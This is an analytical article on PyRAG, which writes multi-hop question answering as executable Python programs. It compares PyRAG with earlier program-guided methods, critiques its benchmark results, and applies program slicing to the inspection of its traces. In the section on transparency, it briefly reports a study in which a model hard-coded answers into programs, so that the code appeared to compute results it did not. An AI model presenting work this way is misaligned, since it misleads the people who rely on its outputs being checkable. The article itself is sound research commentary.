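# Writing multi-hop question answering as executable programs: what it makes inspectable and what it verifies

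## Multi-hop questions and the ways to record reasoning about them

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that need two or more facts, usually from different documents. Often a later lookup depends on the result of an earlier one. Language models are unreliable at this from memory alone, so most systems search a body of text, read the results and search again. Someone checking the answer needs to inspect the intermediate findings, and how easy that is depends on the form in which the system recorded them. One proposal is for the language model to write the whole chain as a short computer program, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, built a system of this kind, PyRAG, in Python.

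Any such system searches with a retriever, which takes a query in ordinary words and returns the few passages it scores as most relevant from a corpus that may be all of Wikipedia. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a language model those passages before it answers, so that it can read instead of relying on memory. In *Demonstrate-Search-Predict*, Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, "How many storeys are in the castle David Gregory inherited?" without giving it any passages, and it made up a castle.

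Adding one search did not help, because the retriever found no passage that answers the question directly. The question can be answered in two steps, by asking which castle Gregory inherited (Kinnairdy Castle) and then how many storeys Kinnairdy Castle has. This is called a bridge question because something it doesn't name, here the castle, connects the two facts. The query about storeys can't be written until the castle's name is known.

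A comparison question such as "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?", an example from Shi and colleagues, names both men, so a system can look up their birth dates in either order. It must then keep both dates to compare them. Some questions combine the two types. To find out whether the director of *Inception* was born before the director of *Jurassic Park*, a system needs two bridges and then a comparison.

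### A single search, a running commentary, a program

The simplest RAG systems search once and answer. They record the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, but no intermediate steps. That may be enough for a single fact, since a reader can look for the answer in the passages. On multi-hop questions, the method mostly fails. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters and one search per question got 4.7% of the answers right on MuSiQue, one of the harder multi-hop benchmarks.

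In a search agent, a language model repeatedly writes reasoning, issues a query, and reads the retrieved passages until it decides to stop. Some agents do this from instructions alone, while others are trained to do it with rewards for correct answers. In both cases, the record is a continuous text of reasoning interspersed with queries and passages.

Shi and colleagues find this text hard to check. Intermediate results are buried in sentences. A birth date, for example, appears halfway through one paragraph and is restated in other words in the next, so there is no single place to look up the value the agent is using. Queries can also drift to the wrong entity. In their illustration, an agent that needs John William Henry II retrieves Henry II of England instead, and nothing in the format ties the words of a query to the name in the question. When something goes wrong, only the language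 model that made the mistake is available to catch it.

These complaints are reasonable, though the Henry II case is an illustration and doesn't show how often agents drift. Prose reasoning is also clearer than the complaints suggest, since an agent's log can hold its exact queries and the exact passages they returned. It lacks an equally exact record of what the model took from each passage and where it used that information. Shi and colleagues partly agree, since their own comparison table gives search agents full marks for interpretability. The agents lose marks on planning and on catching errors, and get none for having an "executable interface", a criterion that only a program could meet.

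As a program, the castle question might look like this:

```
docs1 = retrieve("Which castle did David Gregory inherit?")
castle = answer("Which castle did David Gregory inherit?", docs1)
docs2 = retrieve(f"How many storeys does {castle} have?")
storeys = answer(f"How many storeys does {castle} have?", docs2)
```

The function `retrieve` searches for passages, and `answer` gives a question and some passages to a language model, which returns a few words. After the second line runs, `castle` holds one value, and the curly brackets insert that value into the next query. A language model writes a new program like this for each question, and a Python interpreter runs it. The interpreter does not read the passages, so two of the four lines, the ones that call `answer`, still depend on a language model's judgement.

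### Where the programs came from

Translating questions into an executable formal language is an old problem. In 2022 several groups found that a language model could do this after seeing only a few worked examples, and much of the early work was on arithmetic. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write its reasoning steps as Python and left the calculation to the interpreter, because models often break a word problem into the right steps and then get the arithmetic wrong. On a set of school problems with one number swapped for a random one of up to seven digits, PAL beat step-by-step reasoning in prose (known as chain of thought) by roughly 40 points. Gao and colleagues also compared 25 of the prose solutions with the model's solutions to the original, small-number versions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the failures were mostly due to arithmetic.

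Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, did much the same thing in the same month and extended it to financial questions, with the relevant tables and text in the prompt. They argue for using an interpreter because a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

Some questions about a table need knowledge that is not in it. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of finding the best-selling shirt made in North America from a table that lists countries but not continents. Its system, Binder, writes a database query or a piece of Python with a call to a language model inside it. The model decides whether each country is in North America, and the query treats the replies as another column. This model call is an early form of PyRAG's `answer`.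 Binder raised accuracy on a standard set of table questions modestly, from 61.1% with plain database queries to 64.6%, but it let programs handle questions that the query language alone could not express.

Other groups then applied the method to questions about the world. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) had a model work out whether a pear would sink in water. The model wrote the densities of pears and water as statements in a logic language, and a solver derived the answer from them. *HPE* (Liu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) turned multi-hop questions into nested expressions in which an operation called JOIN puts the answer to one simple question into the wording of the next. Later work includes *π-CoT* (2025), which writes multi-hop questions as queries in Prolog, a logic programming language.

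*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProgramFC, a fact-checker that takes a claim and returns true or false. It is the system in this group most similar to PyRAG. Given the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, a language model writes a four-step program. The program checks whether Cameron was born in Canada, answers the question of who directed *Interstellar*, checks whether that person was born in Canada, and joins the two verdicts with a logical "and". When the program runs, it inserts the second step's answer, Christopher Nolan, into the claim that the third step checks.

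### Did the earlier programs have their evidence in advance?

Shi and colleagues distinguish PyRAG from earlier program-guided methods, which they say assume that the evidence is available before reasoning starts, in tables or closed collections of text. In open-domain multi-hop questions, the model writes the program before the intermediate answers are known, and later searches have to depend on the results of earlier ones.

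Many of the listed methods do receive their evidence in advance. PAL's word problems contain the numbers they need, apart from bits of common knowledge such as the days in February. Program of Thoughts and Binder get their tables with the question, and HPE gets 20 passages per question on one benchmark and 10 on another. Faithful Chain-of-Thought fits this description less well, because the model recalls facts such as the density of a pear while writing the program, which is a different weakness from having evidence in advance.

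The claim is wrong about ProgramFC, which Pan and colleagues tested in three settings. The system received the right documents in one and no documents in another. In the third, the "open-book" setting, it searched the opening sections of 5.2 million Wikipedia pages step by step as the program ran. Pan and colleagues give the same reason for this as PyRAG does, which is that some of what a search needs, such as Nolan's name, is found only during earlier steps. Calling this corpus closed does not make the claim right, because PyRAG also searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, from 2018.

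In the open-book setting, on claims that need four facts, searching step by step improved the share of necessary paragraphs among the top ten results by 37.1% over a single search, but the verdicts barely improved. Guessing would score about 50. ProgramFC scored 59.2 with one program per claim and 57.7 with five programs voting, compared with 57.3 for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, when it judged the claims directly.

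The paper with the castle is another precedent. In it, Khattab and colleagues (2022) wrote Python programs that call a retriever and a language model and build later queries from earlier results. They reported relative gains of 8% to 39% over a single search. In their framework, though, a developer writes the program once for a whole type of question. Its successor, *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), keeps the hand-written structure and automates the prompts. A compiler runs the program on training questions, keeps the runs that led to right answers, and uses them as worked examples for each language model call. This raised GPT-3.5's score on the multi-hop benchmark HotpotQA from 32% to 46%. Shi and colleagues do discuss DSPy, and object that its published HotpotQA program always makes two hops and would need a redesign for questions that take three or four.

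PyRAG therefore differs less from these precursors than the paper suggests. As in ProgramFC, a model writes a new program for each question. But it writes ordinary Python instead of a small language with three functions, and each search is a line of the program, whereas ProgramFC searches inside its question and verification steps. The second difference is probably the more important one for someone who wants to inspect the reasoning, because it makes the query and the passages named values in the program.

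### Benchmarks, and what a right answer leaves open

Most of the results for PyRAG and competing methods come from four multi-hop benchmarks. HotpotQA has 7,405 evaluation questions in the version that Shi and colleagues use. 2WikiMultihopQA has 12,576 and covers bridge questions, comparisons and mixtures of the two. MuSiQue has 2,417, each needing two to four hops. Bamboogle has only 125, so one question changes the score by 0.8 points.

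The setting can affect a score as much as the benchmark does. Liu and colleagues report 45.5% on MuSiQue, almost ten times the figure for a single search quoted above. We can learn very little about programs by comparing the two scores, because Liu and colleagues' system had trained on MuSiQue questions and had 20 passages to read, while the other model had no such training and had all of Wikipedia to search.

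The usual score is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalising case, articles and punctuation. EM can count a correct answer as wrong because of its format. Cheng and colleagues had to add their own check because database queries return 1 where the reference answer is "yes". A more important limitation here is that EM measures only the final answer.

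One of the successes Shi and colleagues present is a question about whether *Freakonomics* and *In the Realm of the Hackers* are both American documentaries. The correct answer is no. PyRAG's program put two questions about each film to the language model (is it a documentary, and is it American?) and combined the four replies in Python. The result was "no", which receives full credit under exact match. But one of the replies, that the 2010 film *Freakonomics* is not a documentary, was wrong. The error did no harm only because the program also correctly found that the other film is not American.

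Saying that such a record "shows the reasoning" could mean that a reader can see the steps, that the steps are correct, or that the steps produced the answer. In this program, all four replies are visible and Python computed "no" from only those four values, but one of the steps is incorrect.

Prose can pass on the first question and fail on the last. Lyu and colleagues reproduce a chain of thought for a maths problem in which the final answer is 0 but the number 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning. A program can fail in the same way. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for programs in the Program of Thoughts style. On tasks that suit computation, more than half of the programs had the answer typed in. In one that they print, the model counted in the comments, which Python ignores, and then set the variables to the totals it had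 reached. The code ran, but running it did not check the counting.

An interpreter will faithfully execute a wrong program, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The opening example in *PAL* illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally. A model reasoning in prose has to work out how many loaves a bakery has left after baking 200, selling 132 and getting 6 back from a shop. It subtracts the 6 instead of adding them and gets 62. Its arithmetic is correct, so the same steps in Python would also have given 62.

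## How a question becomes a program, and how well it answers

PyRAG splits the work among three language model roles, which Shi and colleagues call agents. A decomposer breaks the question into smaller ones, a planner writes a Python program from them, and an answerer handles each `answer` call while the program runs. The basic version involves no extra training and uses a 7-billion-parameter model for each role. The decomposer and answerer both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and the planner uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, its counterpart specialised for code.

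### Splitting the question

The decomposer must return the shortest possible list of single-fact questions, each of which a search engine could answer on its own. It replies in JSON, a standard data format, so that code can read the list. If the code can't read the reply, the system retries up to three times. If the retries also fail, it passes on the original question as the only item in the list.

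The "on its own" requirement does not suit bridge questions, because their second lookup needs the result of the first. The example list in the decomposer's prompt has this problem. Its three questions are who directed *Inception*, who directed *Jurassic Park*, and when Christopher Nolan was born. The third question uses Nolan's name, which is the answer to the first, before anyone has looked it up. The list also has no question about when the other director was born.

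Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, see this as a general weakness of plans written before any searching, since the model has to guess entities it hasn't found. In one of their examples, another system, LogicRAG, was asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. It planned to look up the composer's label without first finding the guitarist, so it named the owner of the wrong label.

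PyRAG is less prone to this because its planner can use a variable where the decomposer guessed a name. But the planner still has to decide in advance which facts to look up and how they connect, and a program that starts from the composer will also end at the wrong label.

### The planner's rules

The planner receives the original question, the decomposer's list and one worked example, and it returns nothing but code. It can call `retrieve(query)` and `answer(query, docs)`, but it can't choose how many passages a search returns. It can also call `answer` without any passages, in which case the answerer works only from the text of the query. The main rules are:

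- Passages retrieved for a smaller question go into the `answer` call for that question.
- Later queries insert earlier answers by variable name, as in `f"When was {director1} born?"`.
- Every variable needs a value before the program uses it.
- The program must not take apart what `answer` returns, for example by splitting it at commas or extracting a year.
- The last line must set `final_answer` to the result of an `answer` call without documents.

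The final call also has a fixed form, which lists the facts found so far after the word "Given" and then repeats the original question word for word. Shi and colleagues use this form to stop the planner from writing a name it has found into the question, which would reveal the answer.

The answerer has one prompt for each kind of call. When it has passages, it must use only those, reason in one to three sentences, cite the passages by number and then give a short answer of the right type, such as a name for a "who" question. If the passages don't support an answer, it should reply "unknown", a reserved answer called a sentinel.

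When the model has no passages, it must combine the listed facts. The prompt for this case forbids answering a "who" or "when" question with "yes" or "no", because the model would otherwise sometimes confirm the facts instead of answering. With or without passages, the variable receives only the short answer, so the reasoning and the passage numbers don't reach the later steps.

### Jed Hoyer and John William Henry II

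The code repository, which GasolSun36 published as *PyRAG*, includes a full run of the question "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" The decomposer returned two questions, one about each man's birth, and the planner wrote five statements. Here they are with the returned values as comments and the text of the last call cut short:

```
docs1 = retrieve("When was Jed Hoyer born?")            # five passages
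jed_birth = answer("When was Jed Hoyer born?", docs1)   # "December 7, 1973"
docs2 = retrieve("When was John William Henry II born?")            # five passages
john_birth = answer("When was John William Henry II born?", docs2)  # "September 13, 1949"
final_answer = answer(f"Given: Jed Hoyer was born {jed_birth}, ...")  # "John William Henry II"
```

The first line sends the question to the retriever, which returns the five most similar passages from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The top passage is from the article on Hoyer, an American baseball executive, and opens with his date of birth. The second line sends the question and the passages to the answerer, and Python stores the reply as `jed_birth`.

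The third and fourth lines do the same for Henry. The top passage comes from an article titled "John W. Henry", so the retriever found the right man and not the English king, although the title uses a different form of his name.

In the last line, Python inserts both dates into the text of the query. The answerer then receives two facts and the original question, and returns "John William Henry II", which is correct. The language model, not Python, compares the dates and determines that 1949 comes before 1973.

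On their project page, Shi and colleagues show a different program for this question. It extracts the two dates, converts them to Python's date format and compares them with a less-than sign. A comment in the code marks this as a step that Python handles. The program breaks two of the planner's rules, because it takes apart what `answer` returned and doesn't end with an `answer` call.

Some of the successes in the paper also break the rules. The *Freakonomics* program combines its four replies in Python. Another program extracts 1939 and 1910 from two replies and subtracts to find how old Virginia Bruce was when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring*. Planners sometimes ignore instructions, so these may be real outputs, but Shi and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The case studies are therefore a poor guide to how much a typical PyRAG program calculates for itself.

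While a program runs, the system adds each step and its result to an execution trace, which it saves at the end with the code and the answer. The code runs inside the main process with no protection, and GasolSun36 warns users to isolate it for any use other than research.

### Repairs and wider searches

PyRAG has two ways to recover when something goes wrong during a run, and neither needs training.

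Before running a program, the system checks that it is valid Python. If it isn't, the planner gets the location of the error and tries again, up to three times. If the program raises an exception while running, for example because a variable has no value, the planner gets the question, the failing code, Python's error message and a reminder of the rules that planners most often break. The planner then writes a corrected program and the system runs it, repeating this repair up to three times if needed.

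Shi and colleagues stress that the error message comes from Python, not from a model judging its own work. This is an advantage, but only for detecting the error. The same planner writes the repair, and it could stop the crash by changing what the program looks up.

The other deals with missing evidence. When an `answer` call returns a sentinel such as "unknown" or "cannot answer", the system repeats the search with ten passages instead of five and asks again. This happened on about 20% of questions in a sample, compared with 5% for repairs. The system retries only once per step and stores the second result in the variable, even if it is another "unknown".

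In one published example, the question is which Mexican Formula One driver has reached the podium besides the Force India driver born in 1990. The step that looks up the Force India driver returned "unknown" with five passages and "Pedro Rodríguez and Sergio Pérez" with ten. The second result must be wrong, since the question is about one driver. But the prompt for the final call listed both names as Mexican drivers with podiums and requested the one other than Pérez, so the program returned "Pedro Rodríguez", the correct answer. Shi and colleagues count this as a successful recovery. Retrieving more passages did supply a name the program needed, but the step it was meant to fix still holds a wrong value.

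### Training the three agents

Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version called PyRAG-RL. In this method, a model attempts a question several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. They started from a single model and trained it for each role in turn, keeping the other two agents fixed.

The answerer came first because it produces the last step of every chain, so a weak answerer would make good programs score low. The planner came next. The decomposer came last, when the answerer and planner were already strong and their mistakes affected its score less.

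The training set has 87,925 questions. Only 8,757 of them are multi-hop questions, from HotpotQA, and the rest are single-fact questions from a dataset called Natural Questions. For each attempt the system runs the whole pipeline and compares the final answer with the reference answer:

reward = 0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × EM

EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the answer is "John Henry II" and the reference is "John William Henry II", the shares are 1 and 3/4, so F1 is about 0.86 and the reward is 0.6. The full name would get a reward of 1.

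This formula does not use the intermediate values. If the answerer had given Hoyer's birth year as 1963, ten years too early, the program would still have identified Henry as older and received full marks.

### Accuracy without training

Shi and colleagues tested the untrained version on the four multi-hop benchmarks and on PopQA, a set of 14,267 single-fact questions. All the methods that search used the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia. The strongest competitors were IRCoT, which alternates steps of prose reasoning with searches, and ITER-RETGEN, which alternates between searching and drafting an answer. These are the exact match scores, in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B:

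| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 26.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| IRCoT | 32.6 | 32.7 | 24.8 | 9.1 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| ITER-RETGEN | 31.4 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 8.7 | 29.6 | 26.2 |
| PyRAG | 33.5 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 11.8 | 41.5 | 30.8 |

PyRAG has the best score in every column. Its lead over plain RAG is large, but plain RAG searches only once, so it could not be expected to do well on these questions. The 4.6-point lead over ITER-RETGEN is more informative, and about half of it comes from Bamboogle.

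*ARBOR* (2026) describes Bamboogle as a handmade set of two-hop questions that search engines struggle to answer directly, which suits a system that splits questions up. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so PyRAG's 11.9-point lead amounts to about 15 of them, and a score of around 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A single run couldn't produce the published 41.5%, since 51 right answers would give 40.8% and 52 would give 41.6%. The figure could be an average of several runs, though Shi and colleagues don't say so. Without Bamboogle, PyRAG's average lead over ITER-RETGEN is 2.8 points.

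Shi and colleagues repeated the tests with a 72-billion-parameter model. PyRAG averaged 40.9 and ITER-RETGEN 36.3, again a lead of 4.6 points. But the four methods in the table that can search more than once (PyRAG, ITER-RETGEN, IRCoT and Self-Ask) all gained exactly 12.0 points on PopQA and exactly 4.0 on Bamboogle with the larger model. On the other three benchmarks, their gains differ by at most 0.3 points. Separate runs of four different methods would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The paper doesn't comment on the agreement, and until someone explains it, the results for the larger model shouldn't count as independent evidence.

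### Accuracy after training

PyRAG-RL averaged 39.2 on the four multi-hop benchmarks, against 38.9 for ReSearch, an agent trained to search while reasoning in prose. PyRAG-RL scored higher on 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, and ReSearch scored higher on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. One more right answer on Bamboogle would raise a system's four-benchmark average by 0.2 points, close to the 0.3-point lead, so Shi and colleagues reasonably describe the two systems as on a par.

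PyRAG-RL's lead over Search-R1, another trained agent, was larger, at 6.8 points, but it may not hold for other models. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Search-R1 trained with the newer Qwen3-4B, which average about 41 on the same four benchmarks. PyRAG-RL averaged 36.3 with a Qwen3-4B model. The two groups trained their systems separately, so this isn't a fair test of programs against prose, but it suggests that Search-R1's low score against PyRAG-RL was partly due to the model or the training. Kim, Xiao and colleagues' own system, in which the model writes programs only for the searching, averaged about 46.

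### How much of the gain comes from the code?

To find out which parts of PyRAG matter, Shi and colleagues added them to plain RAG one at a time and averaged the scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle. Plain RAG scored 21.3. Splitting the question helped a little, and writing a plan without running it helped more. Running the plan as a program brought the largest gain and took the average to 36.3. (The figure of 21.3 also appears as plain RAG's average in the table of trained systems. That is a mistake, as the four scores in that row average 17.1.)

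Running the program, though, both executes Python code and lets each search use the answers found before it. Any system that carries out its steps in order can also use earlier answers in its searches.

*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) describes a system that carries out a plan step by step without writing a program. The model lists the smaller questions, writing "#1" wherever the answer to the first is needed, and the system replaces "#1" with that answer once it has it. With a 9-billion-parameter model, one pass through this procedure scored 59.8 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 40.7 for the same model reading the results of a single search. Shi and colleagues didn't test a version like this, so their experiment is good evidence for carrying out a plan step by step, but it can't show that the plan needs to be in Python.

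PyRAG's score also depends on the model used as the planner. Replacing the code-specialised model with the general-purpose one lowered the score by 1.8 points on HotpotQA, 6.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.0 on Bamboogle, but made almost no difference to plain RAG. Shi and colleagues conclude that code models have an advantage only when the task is to write a program, which seems right.

The result also affects the comparison with ITER-RETGEN, which used only the general-purpose model. Subtracting these losses from PyRAG's scores would leave it at about 32.2 on HotpotQA, slightly below ITER-RETGEN, and 26.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 2.4 points below. It would still be ahead only on Bamboogle, by about 10 points. The published scores are a fair measure of the whole system, because using a code model is part of PyRAG's design, but they don't show that programs beat prose when both use the same model.

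### Cost

On a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, PyRAG averaged 3.7 language model calls per question and the trained version averaged 3.1, compared with one for plain RAG. Decomposition and planning together count as one call, so the Jed Hoyer question would count as four.

This is few calls for a system that searches several times. Gu reports 3.5 to 5.3 calls for one pass of SupportChain, depending on the benchmark, and up to 16.9 for the full method, which compares answers from several passes.

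Shi and colleagues also say that PyRAG matches Search-R1's accuracy with a modest number of calls, but in their tables for the full HotpotQA set, the untrained PyRAG scores 34.0 and Search-R1 scores 37.0.

### A newer model and a rival method

Most of the models in these experiments, including all the Qwen2.5 ones, date from 2024. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, August 2026) compared PyRAG with its own method using a much newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Both systems answered 1,000 MuSiQue questions by searching the benchmark's full collection of 139,416 passages. Hi-Q got 47.9% exactly right and PyRAG 41.2%, with F1 scores of 59.3 and 52.9 respectively.

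Hi-Q first searches with the original question and stops if the model can answer from the passages. If not, it splits the question in two, answers the first part and uses the result in the second, splitting again where necessary. PyRAG writes its program after reading only the question. It can repair a crash or fetch more passages, but it doesn't split the question differently when a step goes unanswered. Kim, Park and Han think this difference explains Hi-Q's advantage.

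The gap across 1,000 questions is too large to be due to chance. But this is a single comparison, run by the winning system's developers, who give few details of how they set up PyRAG.

PyRAG also beat a method that always searches in several steps, which scored 27.3% in the same setting, about 14 points lower. Writing code doesn't guarantee such a result. Kim, Park and Han also used the older GPT-4o-mini to test a general coding agent that searches the same collection. It scored 16.8%, compared with 24.4% for IRCoT.

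The newer model probably contributed a lot to the gap between PyRAG's 41.2% and the 11.8% that Shi and colleagues reported for MuSiQue, but the later test also used a far smaller collection of passages and a different sample of questions.

Later work doesn't settle whether planning in advance is a mistake. DeFT-RAG, from October 2026, generates each question after getting the answer to the previous one. Kang and Li report that it was more accurate on MuSiQue than all thirteen methods they compared it with. A month later, SupportChain planned all its questions at the start and reached 63.0 F1 on MuSiQue. It used a much smaller model, but its search was also easier because it covered fewer than 12,000 passages.

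### Why accuracy doesn't measure transparency

All of these scores measure how often a system gives the right answer. They don't support PyRAG's other claim, that its reasoning is open to inspection, because a system can become more accurate while its reasoning becomes harder to inspect.

This can happen through memory. Kim, Park and Han gave two models MuSiQue questions without any passages. GPT-4o-mini got 13.1% right, and the stronger GPT-5 got 25.0%. When GPT-5 rewrote questions as part of Hi-Q, it often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. Partly for this reason, the researchers kept GPT-4o-mini for their main tests.

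If a PyRAG planner or answerer did the same, the program would contain a correct name that none of the retrieved passages supported. Accuracy would rise, but it would be harder to tell from the trace where the answer came from.

The untrained system makes 3.7 calls per question. One writes the program and, if the program follows the rules, another gives the final answer, which leaves at most 1.7 for looking up facts. The trained system has at most 1.1 left, although HotpotQA questions combine facts from more than one document. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to better-aimed queries and fewer retries. That may be part of it, and one search can sometimes return both facts. But unless many programs skip the final call, training seems to have produced programs that often look up only one thing, so the trained system records fewer of the steps behind its answers even though it gets more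 of them right.

Shi and colleagues didn't test transparency directly. Such a test would measure how often and how quickly people find the faulty step in PyRAG traces and search agents' logs that contain known errors.

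## State, data dependencies and traces: what can be read from a program

Someone looking for the faulty step in a PyRAG run can read the values of its variables, the links between its steps, and the list of steps that ran. Software engineers defined all three in the 1980s for debugging tools, and the definitions apply to question answering with few changes.

The state is a map from variables to values. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, takes it as a snapshot just before a statement runs. In the Jed Hoyer program, this was the state just before the final call:

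| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| `docs1` | five passages, the first about Jed Hoyer |
| `jed_birth` | "December 7, 1973" |
| `docs2` | five passages, the first about John W. Henry |
| `john_birth` | "September 13, 1949" |

A data dependency runs from step *i* to step *j* when step *j* uses a variable that step *i* was the last to set. If writes(*i*) is the set of variables that step *i* sets and reads(*j*) is the set that step *j* uses, then:

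*i* → *j* if *i* comes before *j*, some variable *v* is in both writes(*i*) and reads(*j*), and no step between them sets *v*.

The condition about the steps in between comes from Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*. It matters when a program reuses a variable name. The *Freakonomics* program stores the results of all four searches in one variable, `ctx`, so each `answer` call depends only on the search just before it.

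The Jed Hoyer program has four dependencies: 1 → 2, 3 → 4, 2 → 5 and 4 → 5. The lookups of Hoyer and Henry don't depend on each other, so they could run in either order. In the castle program, the second search depends on the first answer, because the query about storeys contains the castle's name.

The trace is the ordered list of steps that ran, each with the value it produced. If the trace is complete, a reader can rebuild the state at any point by reading the list up to that point and keeping the latest value of each variable.

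### The plan and the run

The program records what the planner intended before any search took place. The trace records what happened, and it can look quite different. The *Freakonomics* program has one search line and one answer line inside a loop over two films and two properties, so its trace has eight calls. A branch that Python skipped appears in the program but not in the trace.

A reader needs both the program and the trace. In the example run that GasolSun36 published, the trace shows each query with its text already filled in. If such a trace contains a search for "When was Christopher Nolan born?", the program may have inserted Nolan's name from an earlier answer, or the planner may have written it directly into the query. The trace would look the same in both cases, and only the program shows which one occurred.

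This is probably the clearest advantage of a program over a search agent's log. The log also contains the exact queries, but a reader can't tell from it whether the agent copied a name from a passage or remembered it.

### Values that choose the next step

Data dependencies don't cover every way in which one step can affect another. The version of the Jed Hoyer program that PyRAG's developers show on their project page compares the dates in Python and then picks one of two names. Spread over four lines, the choice looks like this:

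```
if jed_date < john_date:
    result = "Jed Hoyer"
else:
    result = "John William Henry II"
```

Python ran the last line, which uses no variables. The planner had written Henry's name there before any date was looked up, so the line has no incoming data dependency. The dates affected the answer by determining which line ran. This is a control dependency, which Korel and Laski define as a link from a test to the steps inside the branch or loop that it controls.

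Someone who checked only the data dependencies would conclude that the answer did not depend on the searches. They would need to check the control dependency to distinguish this program from one in which the planner had simply typed in "John William Henry II" as the answer. Stein and colleagues found that models do write programs with the answer typed in.

### Collecting every step that could matter

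Program slicing uses both kinds of link to find every step that could have affected a chosen value. Weiser cites an earlier study in which experienced programmers did this in their heads while debugging.

A slicer starts from one variable at one step. It finds the step that last set the variable, then the steps that set whatever that step used, along with any tests that decided whether those steps ran. It keeps going back until it finds nothing new, and the steps it has collected are the slice. Weiser requires a slice to be a working program that gives the chosen variable the same values as the full program.

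In the Jed Hoyer program, the slice for `john_birth` contains only steps 3 and 4, so a reader can ignore the lookup of Hoyer if Henry's birth date looks wrong.

Slices tend to include too much. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would also have to solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Practical slicers therefore keep every step that might matter.

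Korel and Laski's dynamic version works from a single run, so it can leave out more of the program than Weiser's method, which works from the program's text and allows for every possible input. It also treats each entry in an array (a numbered list of values) as a separate variable. Their example is a 15-instruction sorting program run on the numbers 2 and 4. Because these are already in order, the slice for the second number shrinks to two instructions, the one that reads the input and the one that prints the output.

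The same refinement helps with the *Freakonomics* program, which stores its four replies in one Python dictionary. One reply, that *Freakonomics* is not a documentary, is wrong. If the dictionary counts as a single variable, any of the eight calls could have affected that reply. Treating each entry as a separate variable reduces the slice to one search and one `answer` call, plus the loop that ran them.

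Slicing has less to offer on a simple chain. For the castle question, the slice for the final answer is the whole program.

Language model calls also make slices coarser. When the code of an outside routine is unavailable, Weiser's slicer has to treat the routine as reading and changing every variable it can access. PyRAG's answerer only returns text, so it can't change other variables. But the program doesn't show which parts of a prompt the answerer used, so a slicer has to treat the reply as depending on the whole prompt.

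### The Apple Remote

One of PyRAG's published failures shows how useful the links can be. The question asks what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed to work with. That program is Front Row, Apple's software for playing media, and the reference answer is "keyboard function keys". PyRAG answered "iPod Touch, iPad". These are the steps and their data dependencies:

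| Step | Variable | What the step does | Value | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ctx_p` | searches for the program the Apple Remote was designed for | passages | nothing |
| 2 | `program` | answers that question | "Front Row" | 1 |
| 3 | `ctx_d` | searches for other devices that can control iTunes | passages | nothing |
| 4 | `device` | answers that question | "iPod Touch, iPad" | 3 |
| 5 | `final` | combines the findings | "iPod Touch, iPad" | 2, 3, 4 |

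Steps 3 and 4 should have used the variable `program`, but the planner wrote "iTunes" in both, so neither step is linked to step 2. As a result, the system found the right program but looked up the devices for iTunes.

The slice for `device` contains only steps 3 and 4, so nothing the system found about the Apple Remote affected the list of devices. The slice for the final answer doesn't reveal the problem, because it includes all five steps. The final prompt inserts both `program` and `device` and joins them into a false statement that the iPod Touch and iPad can control Front Row.

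For the same reason, the check for unused variables in many code editors would find nothing wrong. A check that required every name in a query either to appear in the question or to come from a variable would catch the error, because "iTunes" does neither. This check could run before the first search and wouldn't need a language model to judge any passages.

The check would raise a false alarm if a planner wrote "United States" where the question has "American". It would also miss a query that uses a name from the question in the wrong place, such as one asking what can control the Apple Remote. A single published failure doesn't show how many errors the check would catch in practice.

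The Apple Remote failure is a case of entity drift, and PyRAG's developers label it as one. Yet they claim on the project page that storing intermediate results as variables means "No entity drift". Variables let a planner carry the right name forward, but the planner can still fail to use them. The developers' more modest claim, that the program makes the drift easy to locate, holds up well here.

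The program alone doesn't show which model introduced the error. The planner wrote its code before any search, so "iTunes" must have come from a model's memory. But the decomposer could have put it in the list of smaller questions first. GasolSun36 includes that list in the results of each run, so a user could check there.

### What a link can prove

A missing link is stronger evidence than a present one. In the Jed Hoyer run, the link from step 4 to step 5 shows that Henry's birth date was in the final prompt, but not that the answerer used it. The prompt also repeats the original question, so the answerer could have replied from its training data about the two men without using either date. In some of PyRAG's other failures, the final reply contradicts the values in the prompt.

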